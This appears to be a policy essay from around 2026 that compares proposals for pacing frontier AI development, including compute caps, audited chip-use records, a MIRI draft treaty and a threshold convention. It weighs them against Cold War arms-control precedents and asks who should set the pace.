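| Compute cap | A date, January 2027 | Audited records of chip use | Legal liability for false reports | Use outside chips, or mislabel research |
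| Plan A | An international deal | Probably similar records in each country | The other side speeds up again | Run a secret data centre |
| Draft treaty | The treaty takes effect | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and spying | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack as a last resort | Run a secret state project |
| MacAskill's convention | AI crosses an agreed threshold | Agreed measurements of AI progress | None until the convention writes some | Hide the strongest model |

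Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a workable line between the ordinary use of AI in research, which companies have allowed for years, and a loop in which each model builds the next without people understanding it. A company could avoid crossing the line by improving its model a little every week. It could also describe capabilities work as safety work, since Anthropic's voluntary version of the limit lets safety and security researchers use the new model immediately.

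A company that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that this defeats almost every limit on AI research, including waiting periods. He therefore wants companies to prove how they use their computing power before anyone relies on their promises.

#### Capping research

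Larsen and Dean describe how such proof would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs according to whether they help to make AI more capable.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

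The companies would then limit capabilities research to 15% of their computing power. In an example with a slightly looser limit, a company cuts this research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. It can sell more while it researches less, so the cap is much easier to accept than an order to switch the chips off. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

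Larsen and Dean discuss many ways companies could get around their plan. A company could use computers outside the audit, or its managers could sincerely convince themselves that a borderline project was about safety. With much stronger auditing, Larsen and Dean think the error could stay near 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported spending 15%, the limit, might actually be spending 21%, which is two fifths more. That would still be a large cut from 64%.

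Verified records would also help if rivals are racing mainly because neither believes the other will wait. In that case, a credible report that one of them is waiting could change what the other does, and it would work much better than a promise in an essay.

#### Bringing in China

Plan A depends on other countries joining. Its scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, though Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think the reverse order may be better (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down. The prospect of renewed American development would give China a reason to sign an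 agreement and comply with it.

Researchers disagree about how long the United States could wait for an answer. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, is less worried, because America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than its research lead of a few months. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

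But an argument that reassures Americans may discourage China from agreeing. If both countries slow their research while one has nine times the computing power, the one with less is agreeing to stay behind. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two countries negotiate. China might reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps chips for approved uses or a guaranteed share of what AI eventually produces.

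#### Counting chips and operations

Scher and colleagues at MIRI start from the view that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. Their draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and ban runs that use more than 10²⁴. By 2025, companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty would cap new training runs at a tenth of that amount.

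Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and some university laboratories but hardly any households. Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory, because few factories can make them.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body could tighten the limits immediately for up to thirty days if waiting was dangerous, which is much faster than most treaties allow. But surprise inspections need the council's approval, which requires consensus, so as drafted either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each could still use its own intelligence services, and the treaty would let members impose sanctions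 or, as a last resort, attack facilities that were building superintelligence.

*Summary* also describes a gradual route to the treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other about large training runs. Limits would come later. The September incident channel is one of the early steps, and none of the hard ones has been taken yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start building verification tools early, partly because some will take a long time to develop regardless of funding.

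#### Waiting for a threshold

MacAskill's convention would require the least now. States might accept it because they would not have to slow down until a threshold had clearly been crossed, and because none of them yet knows which will be ahead at that point. But they would need to agree on what counts as crossing it. For example, analyses of Anthropic's recent progress gave very different figures for how much it had sped up. If the threshold had been a doubling of the pace, governments could have disagreed about whether a convention was due.

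The leading country would also have a reason to keep its strongest model secret until it no longer needed anyone's agreement. If development continued during the convention, the delegates would be negotiating while AI was advancing fastest. They would have little chance of finishing unless the threshold triggered a pause as well as a meeting.

### Missiles and germs

Rival states have restrained themselves before, even when they deeply distrusted each other. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei compares an AI speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left both sides enough to deter an attack. He thinks each side would similarly give up little by slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

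The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a good example of rivals keeping to agreed limits. Each side could keep up to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules. Each let the other's inspectors in and shared data from its missile tests. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing, but Russia and the United States still met the limits by the end of 2001.

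The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed. The draft AI treaty would require twelve months' notice and would let the other members use that time to make sure the departing state could not build superintelligence. That would be a much stronger exit rule, if a state powerful enough to leave would accept it.

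The ban on biological weapons, also from 1972, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

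AI resembles both cases. The chips are like missiles, because they are expensive, few factories can make them, and large groups of them use enough electricity to attract attention. The ideas are more like germs, because a small team can develop a better training method in an ordinary office, and an inspector may not recognise it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) stresses that limits on chips alone would still let progress continue through better data and algorithms.

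Suppose a group hides just below the draft treaty's limit, running 16 H100 chips at half their top speed. It would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four more years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 days. A treaty that covered only chips would therefore stop working fairly soon, even if every chip were counted, so the draft also restricts some research.

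They hope to verify these restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scale still stayed secret for well over a decade. AI researchers in open countries would be far more likely to talk, but a treaty would also have to work in closed ones.

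START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If talks on an AI treaty began now and took as long, they would finish in 2035. Missile numbers changed slowly enough for a nine-year-old proposal to still make sense, but nobody can be confident that a nine-year-old limit on training runs would. This makes modest early measures, such as keeping chip records, more valuable. Officials can later use those records to check compliance with whatever limits they agree on.

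### Who should set the pace

Even an effective slowdown could serve the wrong people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefited Anthropic. The company was ahead, was preparing to go public, and wanted the government to make its rivals adopt practices it already followed. Karpf would rather regulators set the rules themselves and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

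He is especially sceptical of the evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the government requires banks to have supervisors, who can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom a company invites could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and failed to stop its fraud. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside may also soon apply for jobs at the company.

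METR's first reports from inside Anthropic are mixed evidence of its independence. METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and publicly disagreed with the company about whether an early warning threshold had been crossed. Captured auditors don't usually do that. But Anthropic was able to redact key evidence because it had set the terms. A law giving evaluators the right to enter companies and publish their findings would address much of Karpf's objection, and by November Amodei was asking for embedded evaluators to be compulsory.

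Anthropic's own measures are some evidence against the purely cynical view. It put off training and releases even though its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement. But the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost much. A more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that Anthropic tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but having a leader also gives them a reason to go faster.

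The same problem would arise if governments set the pace. The draft treaty leaves control to the United States and China, although people everywhere would live with the results. Scher and colleagues admit that the monitoring they propose could help authoritarian governments, but they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. That comparison is fair if the race is the only alternative, but it does not make two governments a good substitute for everyone else.

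### What the extra time would be for

Nearly all these plans aim to make AI safe. In his September essay, Amodei does write that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good. But he mostly argues for time to align and secure models, which is also the work Anthropic moved its staff to.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that it works. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. If they added none about digital minds or the ownership of space, the treaty could end once AI became safe, even if nobody had made progress on those questions. A condition about moral questions would be hard to write because nobody has a test for when people have thought about them enough.

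The plans also provide very different amounts of time. Dai's illustration, in which people must solve all four problems to succeed, gives a rough way to compare them. Under his formula, the chance of success without a pause is 6%.

| Delay | Plan that might provide it | Chance of solving all four problems |
|---|---|---|
| 126 days | A 60-day waiting period | 7% |
| 1 year | The compute cap | 8% |
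| 10 years | Plan A | 32% |
| 30 years | The draft treaty, if it lasts | 77% |

Dai made up the formula to illustrate a point, so the percentages are not forecasts. MacAskill would expect more from the shorter delays, because he thinks the first extra months are worth the most. Ten years is the low end of what Christiano imagined for deliberation while AI systems compete. But Dai once guessed that philosophy might need a century, MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in 2018, and Ord would ideally like thousands of years. No current plan comes close to a long reflection, although a ten-year agreement might give people time to negotiate a longer agreement.

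Slowing the frontier also does little to help in the case of the firm whose AI workers may be conscious, because the firm has already trained its system and only wants to run more copies. The speed limit would stop it from using a new model for AI research but not from renting the model out. The draft treaty would let it keep running existing models under supervision. The compute cap might make matters worse, because a company that raised the share of its chips that serve customers from 19% to 51% could run about 2.7 times as many copies.

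Pacing would help more with choices that depend on AI not yet built, such as which values a superintelligence should have or who may send probes to the stars. It would also help the firm somewhat, though indirectly, if it delayed the rival's next system and so pushed back the firm's deadline.

The records that pacing requires may help the firm's workers more than the delay itself. An auditor who knows how many chips a company uses to run a model can estimate how many copies are running. A legislature could use the same records to enforce a limit of, say, 500 copies instead of five million while a commission studied them. This should be easier than limiting research, because the auditor would only have to count the copies, not decide what each job was for.
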